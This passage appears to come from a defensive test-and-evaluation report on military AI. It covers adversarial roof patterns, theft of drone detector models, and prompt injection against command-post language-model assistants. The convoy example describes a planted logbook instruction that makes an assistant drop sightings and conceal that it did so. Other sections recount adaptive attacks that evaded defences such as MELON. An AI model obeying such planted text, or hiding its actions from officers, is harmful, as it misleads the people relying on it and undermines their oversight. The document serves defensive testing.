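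Compression software often needs sample pictures too, to set the range of the values passed between layers. If an intruder replaced the samples with night pictures, the compressed model might cut off the higher values that occur in daylight. Testers should therefore compress the original model again with their own samples, then run the original and both compressed versions on the same recorded frames. They should compare the results for each kind of truck and lighting, because the overall miss rates could hide a serious loss in one condition.

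### Testing as if one drone had been captured

For this test, the programme gives the team one complete aircraft, without passwords or design documents, and two weeks to test it. Four of the test types in the 2026 manual cover most of the work, but each needs an extra step for the AI component. In the manual, "non-IP" devices are those that don't communicate by internet protocols.

| Existing test type | Usual work | Extra step for the AI component |
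|---|---|---|
| Non-IP device and component testing | Read the storage and debug ports | Find the model, class names, settings and recorded detections |
| Reverse engineering | Analyse the drone's programs | Recover the preprocessing and build a working copy of the detector |
| Hardening verification | Check anti-tamper measures and patching | Look for decrypted weights in memory, and measure the chip's emissions |
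| Penetration testing | Break in through the maintenance port or ground station | Change settings, preprocessing and the model file, and see who notices |

Suppose the team removes the drone's storage on the first day and finds the unencrypted model, a list of 12 vehicle types and 40 hours of video with bounding boxes. By the fourth day, the team has the detector running on a laptop. The team must check that this copy produces the same boxes as the drone on the same frames, because an error in the rebuilt preprocessing would make any later attack look weaker than it is.

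The contractor then encrypts the model, and a second team starts again with a fresh aircraft. This team can't read the weights, but the contractor has forgotten to encrypt the recordings. The team trains an imitation on them, starting from the public weights, and its boxes match the drone's for 90 per cent of trucks. To find out what each kind of theft is worth to an enemy, testers design a roof pattern with each model and try all three patterns on the real drone. These results are invented:

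| Model used to design the pattern | Trucks the drone's detector missed |
|---|---|
| Public detector | 35% |
| Imitation trained on the recordings | 52% |
| Stolen weights | 65% |

An attacker who steals the weights raises the miss rate by 30 percentage points more than one who uses a public detector. Encrypting only the model prevents 13 of those points, so the contractor has to encrypt the recordings as well.

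Some steps, such as measuring emissions for ten days, may take too long for the test schedule. The exercise controllers can then give the team the weights and let it continue as if it had succeeded. Testers call this a white card, and the Department of War expects test reports to describe its use. Otherwise, a reader might think the team had extracted the model.

### What protection costs

Encryption adds no weight and little delay, since the drone can decrypt a 50-megabyte detector in under a second when it starts. The difficulty is where to keep the key, because a captor may find one stored on the drone. The crew could instead load the key before each flight into memory that is erased when the power fails. A captor could not then recover the key from a wreck without power, but a brief power cut in flight would also leave the drone without its detector. Maintenance crews would need to manage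 a key for every aircraft and replace it when they change the computer.

Secure hardware can run the model in a part of the processor isolated from the rest of the computer, but this usually takes longer. If the time per frame increased from 30 to 90 milliseconds, the example drone, flying at 20 metres a second, would travel 1.8 metres between results instead of 0.6. That hardly matters when it is watching a road, but a missile flying at 300 metres a second would travel 27 metres instead of 9.

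Developers may try to save time by protecting or scrambling only some of the weights. *MirageNet* (2026) describes how thieves can identify the scrambled weights because they stand out from the unscrambled ones. Even when a developer scrambles all the weights, a thief can sometimes undo the scrambling by comparing them with the public model they came from. The example drone's detector is based on a public model, so testers should try this comparison.

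A shielded case would make emissions harder to measure, and its sensors would erase the keys when someone opened it. If the case weighed 300 grams, and every 100 grams shortened a flight by two minutes, the drone would lose six minutes of a six-hour mission. Repairs would be a bigger burden than the lost flight time, because a mechanic would have to reload the keys after opening the case, and a hard landing might also erase them.

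These measures are worthwhile, although a skilled laboratory might eventually defeat them. In Zaporizhzhia, the experts could read the module because nobody had encrypted it. Encryption would also have hidden the terrain images and the target list, which an enemy can use immediately without knowledge of machine learning.

Rate limits, which cap the number of queries, are useful for an online service but not for a drone. The example drone processes 648,000 frames on a single six-hour mission, so a lifetime limit low enough to stop an attack with 1.5 million queries would disable the detector during its third flight. The contractor can instead have the drone output boxes without confidence scores. This would slow down an attacker trying to copy the model, because each answer would reveal less, but the operator would no longer see which detections had low confidence.

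## Testing language models and agents in command systems

Once the example drone's detections reach a command post, a language model may summarise them together with intercepted messages, captured documents and web pages. An enemy who can get text into any of these sources can attack the model without painting a truck to fool the drone or recovering a crashed drone. The possible damage depends on what staff use the model for and what it can do without their approval.

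### Office work and targeting

Most US military users of language models use them for office work. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models, and about 500,000 used it almost daily, according to Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026). One use is drafting reports to Congress, according to Hale's *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (2026). The platform offers Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of security testing, according to Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

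Personnel have also built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it search files, send messages or change records. But one official complained that users can't build agents or connect the platform to their inboxes (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Both accounts could be true if most of the 100,000 agents only answer questions, or if some units have more access than others.

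Intelligence and targeting staff use the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built. It had 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Officials credit it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. These figures cover the whole system, including its image recognition, so they don't show how much targeting depends on language models.

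*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes what language models add to the system. Users can upload documents and ask questions about them, or work with assistants that have their own tools. Another feature helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies, and automatically sends approved products to partner networks.

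In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, says the agents don't select or strike targets themselves. It promises rigorous testing but doesn't describe the tests.

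A product's name is a poor guide to its risk because the same product can be put to different uses. Maven now also supports logistics and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), and the Pentagon plans to put the models it uses for office work on its secret and top-secret networks. Testers should judge each use by the data the model receives and the actions it can take.

### Instructions and data in one channel

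A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the tokens so far, it calculates a probability for each possible next one:

$$P(t_{n+1}\mid t_1,t_2,\dots,t_n)$$

The tokens $t_1$ to $t_n$ include the developers' instructions, the user's question and any documents the software has added. Developers can put labels around the documents, but the labels are also tokens, and nothing in the calculation prevents the model from treating a sentence in a captured document as an instruction.

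In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A website that pastes a visitor's text into a database command can end up running commands that the visitor typed. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent separation.

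### From a captured logbook to the commander

Suppose a brigade headquarters receives the example drone's reports. A supply convoy must take either the north road or the south road. Over the past six hours, the drone has reported 9 enemy trucks on the north road and 14 on the south road. The staff have a language-model assistant that searches the brigade's files, marks routes on the map, requests drone flights and sends reports to allies.

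The enemy leaves a maintenance logbook in an abandoned vehicle. Most of it is genuine, but one paragraph contains instructions for any software that summarises the file. The software is to disregard recent drone sightings on the south road because of a camera fault, and not to mention doing so in its answer.

A soldier photographs the logbook, and translation software turns it into text and files it. An officer then asks the assistant which road has fewer enemy vehicles. The search program retrieves the drone reports and several other passages, including the planted paragraph, which names the south road. Another program combines these passages with the question and the developers' instructions.

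The model follows the planted instruction and ignores 12 of the 14 sightings. It reports 2 trucks on the south road and 9 on the north, recommends the south road, and cites two genuine drone reports. The officer opens one of them, finds it accurate and forwards the recommendation. The commander sees a marked route with a short, well-referenced explanation.

A forged report that the south road was empty would probably have done less harm. It would have been one report against 14 sightings, and an analyst could have discounted it because of its source. The planted paragraph instead changed how the assistant treated everyone else's reports. Testers should still try false reports that contain no instructions, because a model can treat them as accurate. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff of the Pentagon's AI office,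 describes deceptive data fed to a military decision aid as a threat.

The enemy can't be sure that anyone will file the logbook, that the search will find the paragraph or that the model will act on it. But the enemy can test the last step on the commercial versions of the models that the Pentagon uses. The military versions have different tuning and instructions, so an attack that works on the commercial versions might still fail against the military ones.

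### Search collections, tools and classification levels

The logbook poisons the documents that the assistant searches, not the data the model learned from. Search programs of this kind usually convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieve the passages closest in meaning to the question. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues planted five passages for each question they wanted to corrupt, in collections of up to millions of passages. The models gave the attackers' chosen answer about 90 per cent of the time, so a large collection offers little protection.

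Staff can delete a planted passage without retraining the model, so this attack is easier to undo than poisoned training data. But if the assistant saves its own summaries in the same collection, the false claim can survive in them. The software should record which passages went into each summary, so that staff can also delete any summary that drew on the planted passage.

An attack can do more damage when the model has tools. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls the text can do whatever those tools allow. On the invented brigade's system, a planted instruction could also make the assistant request a drone flight over the north road. The drone would then stop watching the south road, so no new sightings would contradict the recommendation.

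Agents that users build for themselves are hard to track. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a Pentagon intelligence security official said that monitoring how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. Spending one hour on each of 100,000 agents would take a tester about 50 working years. It makes more sense to test the limits that the platform imposes on every agent, then individually examine the agents that can send data out or change operational records.

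Information can also leak between classification levels. An assistant's search program might have wider access than the person using it, and so reveal a secret detail to someone cleared only for unclassified material. A tool that releases reports to allies could send the wrong one. The Pentagon is starting a pilot that uses AI to manage classification, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). If a model helps to choose a document's marking, an attacker could hide text in the document that instructs the model to choose a lower one.

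Telling the model to keep secrets is weak protection, because an attacker can plant an instruction to reveal them. Before the model receives any material, ordinary code should remove everything the user isn't allowed to see. Testers check this by putting a different made-up code name in documents at each classification level, asking questions from accounts with lower clearance, and searching the answers and outgoing messages for the code names.

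### How often injection works

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The models used tools, wrote code or operated a computer in 41 scenarios. To succeed, participants had to make a model carry out a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final answer, as in the convoy case. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3 per cent of attempts, and every model sometimes failed.

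The security firm Gray Swan has built a benchmark from attacks submitted to its competitions, choosing those that worked on many models. Anthropic published results from a version with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. They appeared in September 2026 in the system card (a developer's account of a model's tests) for Claude Fable 5.1. The system card also covers a harder test. Gray Swan trained an attack program on 40 coding scenarios, and the program made 200 attempts at each. Anthropic ran this test with and without probes, which check incoming material for planted instructions.

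| Test | Model | Attempts that worked | After repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | Not given |
| Public competition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | Not given |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 |
| Trained attacker, no probes | Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 scenarios after 200 |
| Trained attacker, with probes | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 scenarios after 200 |

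The same model looks almost immune in one test and vulnerable in another, mainly because the attacker in the second test was trained on the scenarios and had far more attempts. Real attackers usually have neither advantage, according to Anthropic, but an enemy with a copy of the command software could have both.

The Pentagon can take little reassurance from these figures, because it has been removing Anthropic's models from its classified systems after a contract dispute. On the same benchmark, the best model from another company failed in 9.2 per cent of cases after 15 attempts, and most failed in 24 to 53 per cent. Those results are for public versions, which may have had different safeguards from those used in Maven, so testers have to measure Maven's failure rate themselves.

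A low success rate per attempt can still add up to a high risk. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent. An enemy could make 100 attempts by putting a different instruction in each of 100 documents.

Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model that resists one attack will often resist similar ones. In an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38 per cent after 10 attempts and 99 per cent after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6 and 63 per cent. For the trained attacker against probes, assuming independence gives success in 39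 of the 40 scenarios, more than twice the actual number. Testers should therefore measure repeated attempts directly and report how many scenarios had a successful attack.

### Why a complete fix is unlikely

David C thinks developers may never stop prompt injection completely. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted helper that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority. Training and labelling can make prompt injection harder, but he is wary of filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He says a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

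The best evidence against David C's argument is how quickly the newest models have improved. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios in which it operated a web browser, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. But 129 scenarios is a small enough sample that up to about 2 per cent of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. The trained attacker also beat Opus 5 in 11 of the 40 coding scenarios, even with probes. Successful attacks have become much rarer, but nobody has shown that they can be ruled out, and his argument is about the lack of that guarantee.

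He recommends a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Applied strictly, it would give a model no privileges while it reads a captured logbook, because the enemy wrote the logbook. This makes the rule hard to apply to Agent Network, which is meant to turn intelligence into options for commanders.

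Splitting the work between two models can help protect against text planted in the enemy's documents. The first model reads the documents and can only fill in a form with a place, a time, a vehicle type and a number. Ordinary code checks the form, and the second model, which has the tools, sees only the form. The form has no field for a planted paragraph, but it can still contain a false number, so analysts still have to judge the source.

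### What a crowd can find

The Pentagon's AI office has tried recruiting large groups to look for faults. In January 2025 it announced the results of one pilot that the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran with the military health service. More than 200 clinicians and health-care analysts tested three language models on summarising medical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. They reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases.

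The pilot was useful because the participants knew the work. A nurse can spot a dangerous omission that a security specialist would miss, and an intelligence analyst could probably do the same with a route recommendation. However, testers can't calculate a failure rate from the 800 findings unless they know how many attempts the participants made. The pilot also used medical tasks and looked for bias and error as well as security flaws.

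It is unclear whether the office has repeated the exercise on command software. Vincent reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) that the Pentagon has since renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office and removed most of its leaders from its website, and that spokespersons wouldn't say who runs the Maven Smart System. Testers at least need to know who will receive their findings and pay for repairs.

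A crowdsourced test of the brigade's assistant could use an unclassified copy filled with invented reports. Participants would score only by getting the assistant to change a route or trigger a tool, and the organisers would log every attempt. A crowd tries many ideas but may give up on each quickly, so a smaller expert team should develop the most promising attacks further.

### Testing the brigade's assistant

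The same team should plant the instructions and check the permissions. Kapusta and colleagues warn that penetration testers may look only for familiar software flaws and not examine how altered inputs lead a model to a bad decision.

The team starts by listing everything the assistant reads and who could write to it. The enemy can influence captured documents, intercepted messages and what the drone films, and anyone can publish a web page. A real list can be long. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. The team then lists the tools:

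| Tool | Worst use by an attacker | Limit enforced by ordinary code |
|---|---|---|
| Search the brigade's files | Finds secrets for someone without clearance | Search uses the rights of the person asking |
| Mark routes on the map | Shows a dangerous road as safe | Route remains a draft until an officer signs it |
| Request drone flights | Moves the drone away from the south road | Flight controller must approve, and sees which documents prompted the request |
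| Send reports to allies | Releases secret material | Fixed recipients, and a check of every marking |

Next, the team plants harmless marker instructions in documents, such as one telling the assistant to put a blue square in the sea on a training map. They send each document through the real process of photographing, translating and filing, since translation may garble an instruction. They also run the same documents without the instruction, and repeat every question because a language model can answer it differently each time.

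Suppose the team does 200 runs with marker instructions. The search retrieves the planted document in 120 of them, and in 18 of those the assistant tries to place the square. The permission check blocks 15 attempts, so the square appears on the map 3 times. The assistant's written answer mentions the square in only 1 of the 18 runs, so a team that read only the answers would miss the other 17.

The team should report the results for every stage of the attack. The square appeared in only 1.5 per cent of runs, but the assistant obeyed the instruction in 15 per cent of the runs in which it received it. An enemy who learned to write passages that the search retrieved more often would bring the first figure closer to the second. The team also needs to know whether the defenders noticed the 15 blocked attempts. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because they may come from an attacker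 who is still refining the attack.

Next, the team assumes the attack on the model has succeeded. A tester takes the model's place and sends commands directly to its tools, trying to read secret files, move the drone and send a report to an unapproved recipient. Each command either works or doesn't, as with an ordinary software flaw, and engineers can fix the permission and test it again.

These results also remain useful when the programme changes models, provided the tools and permissions stay the same. The Pentagon replaced the models in Maven within months, and its technology chief wants several suppliers because the best model keeps changing. The team still has to repeat the marker tests for every new model.

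Restricting the assistant's permissions can't prevent the wrong recommendation in the convoy case, because the assistant needed only permission to answer a question. The team tests for this by comparing the roads the assistant recommends with and without the planted paragraph. As a simple protection, ordinary code could count the sightings in the database and display the totals beside the recommendation. The officer would then have seen 14 trucks on the south road next to an answer that mentioned 2.

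### Whether the commander would notice

The Pentagon says commanders remain in charge of every decision that Agent Network supports. Their review is a safeguard only if they often reject bad recommendations, and time pressure makes that harder. According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a decision. But these systems are meant to speed up decisions, and the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* gives the aim as "human decisions at machine speed".

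In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and a British inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that the operators had been trained to trust the software.

In a 1999 laboratory experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a flight simulation. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When it failed to point out an event, they responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had no aid. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that experts make such errors too, that simple practice doesn't prevent them, and that complacency is worst when people are doing several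 tasks at once.

None of this research involved language models. An assistant that cites its sources may make checking easier, or people may skip checking because its explanation is fluent. CSIS suggests that Maven can speed up targeting without weakening judgement, but the evidence it cites is mostly about speed and staff numbers. In one exercise series, about 20 people matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell with more than 2,000, but a smaller team also has fewer people to notice a mistake.

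The Department of Defense's operational test manual, which excludes generative AI, lists response time and workload among its measures of how people and machines work together. It defines response time as how quickly the system responds and workload as how much work the system can handle. Testers should also measure the share of wrong recommendations that people reject.

Testers could mix 60 wrong recommendations with 60 correct ones in a realistic exercise for the brigade and vary the time officers have to review each one. If officers rejected 42 of the wrong ones when they had ten minutes for each, but only 15 when they had one minute, review would stop 70 per cent of bad recommendations at the slower pace and 25 per cent at the faster one. Testers also have to count how many correct recommendations the officers reject, since an officer who rejected everything would catch every wrong one.

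The information officers are given matters as much as the time they have to review it. If they see only the assistant's summary and the reports it cites, ten minutes may not help them find the 12 missing sightings, which appear in neither. Testers should run the exercise once with the summary alone and once with the full count of sightings beside it.

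## Running the tests and measuring the results

Testers measure an attack in four stages: on the model alone, on the model running on its real hardware, on the whole system, and on the system with its operators and defenders. They do this because an attack that works on the model won't affect the mission if an officer rejects the bad recommendation, while a small change in the model's behaviour can do serious damage downstream.

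### From the model to the mission

The table gives figures for the roof pattern that testers designed using the example drone's own model weights. All the figures are invented, and the last two represent results from the 60 passes on the range.

| Stage | Trucks hidden | What the stage adds |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone, on edited pictures | 91% | A baseline, with a perfectly printed pattern |
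| Detector on the drone's computer, same pictures | 84% | Frame scaling, rounded weights, real timing |
| Whole drone over real trucks | 65% | Paint, weather, movement, the camera, data fusion |
| Drone with its crew | 22% missing from the report | People who can watch the raw video and respond |

The first stage is the best place to search for patterns and compare them, because testers can make thousands of attempts a day, but its results are a poor guide to how often an enemy would succeed. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, explains in its call for proposals *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) that most published attacks assume direct control of the model's inputs and full access to its weights, and ignore the changing conditions of the field. DARPA regards the laboratory results as an upper bound and considers it an open question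 how close real attacks would come to it.

A pattern that works on a screen may weaken on a truck roof, but some attacks do more harm outside the first stage of testing. An input that slows the detector down might not cause any missed trucks in tests on stored pictures. On the drone's small processor, the same input could raise the time per frame from 30 to 400 milliseconds. A truck driving at 15 metres a second would then be 6 metres ahead of the box the detector draws around it. Testers would miss this if they dropped every attack that looked weak on stored pictures.

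When a result changes between stages, the team should find out why. It can run the frames recorded in flight through the original detector on a desktop computer. If that detector also misses about 65 per cent of the trucks, the drone's computer didn't cause the fall from 84 per cent, and the team should look at the paint, the camera and the viewing angles. If the contractor retrains the detector partway through testing, the team has to repeat the early stages before it can explain a later result.

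In the last stage, testers should time how long the crew takes to notice that something is wrong. A crew that relies on the detector's boxes might report only 35 per cent of the painted trucks, but 90 per cent once it switches to the raw video. Over a six-hour watch, it would report 72 per cent of the trucks if it switched after two hours and 87 per cent if it switched after 20 minutes. Only the earlier switch meets the 75 per cent requirement, although the detector performs equally badly in both cases. Testers also need flights without any attack, to see how often a crew abandons a detector that is working normally.

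### Attacks designed to beat the defence

Many developers test a defence against a fixed set of attacks that worked on earlier models. This is convenient and makes results easy to compare, but a developer can keep adjusting the defence until every attack in the set fails. An enemy will look for an attack that isn't in the set. Testers can imitate the enemy with an adaptive attack, which they design using knowledge of the defence.

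*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), written mainly by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes adaptive attacks that broke 12 published defences for language models. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

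In each attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes candidate texts, scores how well each one worked, selects the best, and uses them to propose better ones. The researchers built three automated versions. The first used gradients, as image attacks do. The second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, based on the scores. The third kept a pool of attacks and used a language model to vary the most successful. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work.

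| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known kinds of attack | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a second model to screen the input | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

The success rate of a fixed set of attacks was as low as 1 per cent against Spotlighting and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign. A tester who used only that set would have reported both defences as nearly immune.

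Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker a lot, as attacks on the MELON defence show. MELON runs the user's task normally and records the model's actions. It then runs the model again, but asks it only to summarise the material it read. If the model repeats one of its actions, the instruction probably came from the material, not the user. Attackers who knew this wrote instructions that told the model to ignore them whenever it was only summarising, so that the action would not appear in the second run.

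In a selected group of scenarios, the automated search found successful attacks in 69 per cent, while the human participants together found them in all. A good test of the brigade's assistant therefore needs both automated search and human testers.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions, including plenty of computing power and, for the screening models, the confidence score after each attempt. An enemy outside the brigade's network wouldn't see that score. The researchers argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of graphics cards can beat it in a day. This is convincing for software that stays in service for years and that an enemy may copy, but less so for a defence that only has to last for one mission. Testers should therefore record how long each attack took to develop, so that a commander can judge whether the defence would last long enough.

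The experiments covered only language models, but defences for image models have a similar history. Nasr and colleagues recount that researchers regularly broke such defences with variants of simple, known attacks. Training a model on attacks computed in advance gave little protection against new ones. Computing a fresh attack on the current model at every training step worked better.

For the example drone, imagine that the contractor adds a filter that raises an alarm when it sees a high-contrast pattern on a roof. The old pattern now hides a truck without setting off the alarm on only 8 per cent of passes. The team then changes its search program so that it minimises

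$$s(p)+c\,g(p)$$

where $s$ is the detector's confidence that pattern $p$ is on a truck, $g$ is the filter's suspicion score, and $c$ sets how much weight the search gives to avoiding the alarm. The program finds a duller pattern that hides a truck without an alarm on 48 per cent of passes. The 8 per cent describes an enemy who doesn't know about the filter, and the 48 per cent describes one who has taken it from a wreck. The report needs both figures, along with what the team knew and how long it worked.

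When an adaptive attack fails, even a strong one, it shows only that this team couldn't break the defence in the time it had, not that the defence is secure.

### How many trials are enough

If an attack really worked 1 per cent of the time, the chance that it would fail in $n$ independent trials in a row would be $0.99^n$. For 299 trials this is

$$0.99^{299}\approx 0.0495$$

or just under 5 per cent. After 299 trials without a success, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of the same limit, so 60 trials without a success support a rate below about 5 per cent. If the attack succeeds once, the team needs 473 trials in total to support the 1 per cent claim.

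The claim covers only the attack and conditions that the team tested. If the 299 passes all used one pattern on dry, sunny days, they are no evidence about a better pattern or rain. An enemy doesn't choose at random from the testers' collection of patterns, so the 1 per cent isn't the chance that an enemy will succeed.

More often, the team wants to know whether an attack makes performance worse. It flies some passes with the attack and some without, and compares the detection rates. For each of the two groups, it needs about

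$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

passes. Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the detection rates without and with the attack, and $\bar p$ is their average. The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference where there is none to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

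| Fall in detection rate | Passes needed in each group |
|---|---|
| From 90% to 50% | 20 |
| From 90% to 70% | 62 |
| From 90% to 80% | 199 |
| From 90% to 85% | 686 |

A small test can reveal a severe attack but will probably miss a moderate one. If the team flies 20 passes in each group and finds no significant difference, the attack could still be hiding one truck in five.

The drone's requirements have the same problem. The crew reported 78 per cent of the trucks with the computed pattern, above the required 75 per cent, but after only 60 passes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66 to 87 per cent. If it is 78 per cent, the team would need about 1,250 passes, or 125 hours of flying at ten passes an hour, to have a good chance of showing that it exceeds 75 per cent. If the true rate were 85 per cent, about 100 passes would be enough, so a programme can avoid a lot of testing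 by designing the system to exceed its requirement by a comfortable margin.

But 60 passes were enough to judge the detector on its own. It missed 39 trucks, so its true miss rate is plausibly between 52 and 76 per cent, well above the 40 per cent limit.

Testers can also mislead themselves by reporting the best of many patterns. Suppose they test 20 patterns on ten passes each, and every pattern has a 50% chance of hiding a truck on any pass. At least one pattern will succeed on eight or more passes by luck about two-thirds of the time. The team should pick the most promising pattern from these flights, then measure it again on new flights.

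### Ten frames can be one trial

All these calculations assume independent trials, which neighbouring video frames are not. Consider a patch that leaves the detector able to find a truck in 30 per cent of frames. If each frame were a fresh chance, the detector would find the truck at least once in ten frames with a probability of

$$1-0.7^{10}\approx 0.97$$

and the patch would look harmless. But the ten frames are nearly identical, so the 30 per cent may mean that the detector finds the truck in every frame on three passes out of ten, and in none on the other seven. The patch then defeats all ten frames on 70 per cent of passes.

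Statisticians allow for this by estimating how many independent frames a recording is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of frames, $m$ is the number in each pass, and $\rho$ measures how similar the results within a pass are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Sixty passes of 250 frames give 15,000 frames, but if $\rho$ is 0.9, they give only as much information as about 67 independent frames, barely more than the number of passes. Counting each pass as one trial from the start is simpler.

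Results from different passes can also be linked. If all 60 passes use one printed sheet on one afternoon, a printing fault or unusual haze will affect every result, so the team should make several copies of each pattern and spread the flights over several days. In tests of the brigade's assistant, asking the same question about one planted document 100 times shows how consistently the model reacts to that document. Testing 100 differently worded documents would show much more about how it reacts to planted text in general.

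### Choosing conditions and test data

The example drone's team might want to know how five things affect the roof pattern: height, cloud, background, the truck's speed and the direction of approach. With two settings for each, there are 32 combinations. To detect a fall from 90 to 70 per cent by changing one thing at a time from a standard condition, the team would need 62 passes in that condition and 62 for each change, or 372 in all.

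A factorial design instead tests every combination of the five settings. The team flies each of the 32 combinations four times, for a total of 128 passes. Each setting divides the passes in half, with 64 at the lower height and 64 at the greater height, for example, so the same flights serve for all five comparisons. They can also reveal effects that depend on two settings at once, such as a pattern that works from high up only under cloud, although the team may need more passes to be sure of these.

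The team should look at the combinations in which the drone did worst, as well as the average over all 32, because an enemy can wait for the weather that suits it. But four passes are too few to judge any one combination. If the pattern hides trucks on half of all passes regardless of conditions, about two of the 32 combinations will show four misses out of four by chance. The team should therefore fly each of the worst combinations another 20 or 30 times.

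For the first stage, testers should set aside pictures from complete flights, preferably from places and dates that don't appear in the training data. If a contractor instead shuffles all the frames from 40 flights and sets aside a tenth for testing, the training and test sets will contain almost identical pictures, and the detector will do well on trucks it has practically seen before.

A test set also becomes less reliable with reuse, because each time the developers see the results and adjust the detector, they fit it a little more closely to those particular pictures. The independent set that the operational test manual requires should therefore stay unused until the final measurement. The attacks used in that measurement should also be kept from the contractor until then, because a pattern the contractor has seen is no longer a fair test of its defence.

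### Checking a simulation against real flights

Simulation can cover weather and terrain that the range doesn't have, but only if someone has compared it with real results. The fairest way is to write down the simulation's predictions before the test flights. For the example drone, suppose the simulation predicts that the pattern will hide 70 per cent of trucks at 300 metres and 20 per cent at 1,500 metres, but in flight it hides 66 and 45 per cent. The team discovers that the real camera sharpens distant images, which makes the pattern stand out more, and that the simulation omitted this effect. The simulation is accurate enough at short range, but by relying on it at long range the team would have missed a serious weakness.

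A simulation that correctly predicts how often the detector finds ordinary trucks may still be wrong about trucks painted with an attack pattern, because the pattern's effect can depend on fine details of colour and sharpness that make no difference to detecting an ordinary truck. The team therefore has to validate the simulation with the attack included.

Good models of the enemy are also scarce. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) reports in *Test and Evaluation Resources* that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the department can build and validate detailed models of them. Recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two validated threat models for operational testing. The office also wants simulations that can apply several attacks in sequence, which testers would need to represent an enemy who first jams the drone's navigation and then shows it a painted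 truck.

Testers can use Bayesian methods to combine simulated and real results, starting from an estimate based on earlier evidence and updating it with new data. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) used this approach to combine results from contractor, developmental, live-fire and operational tests.

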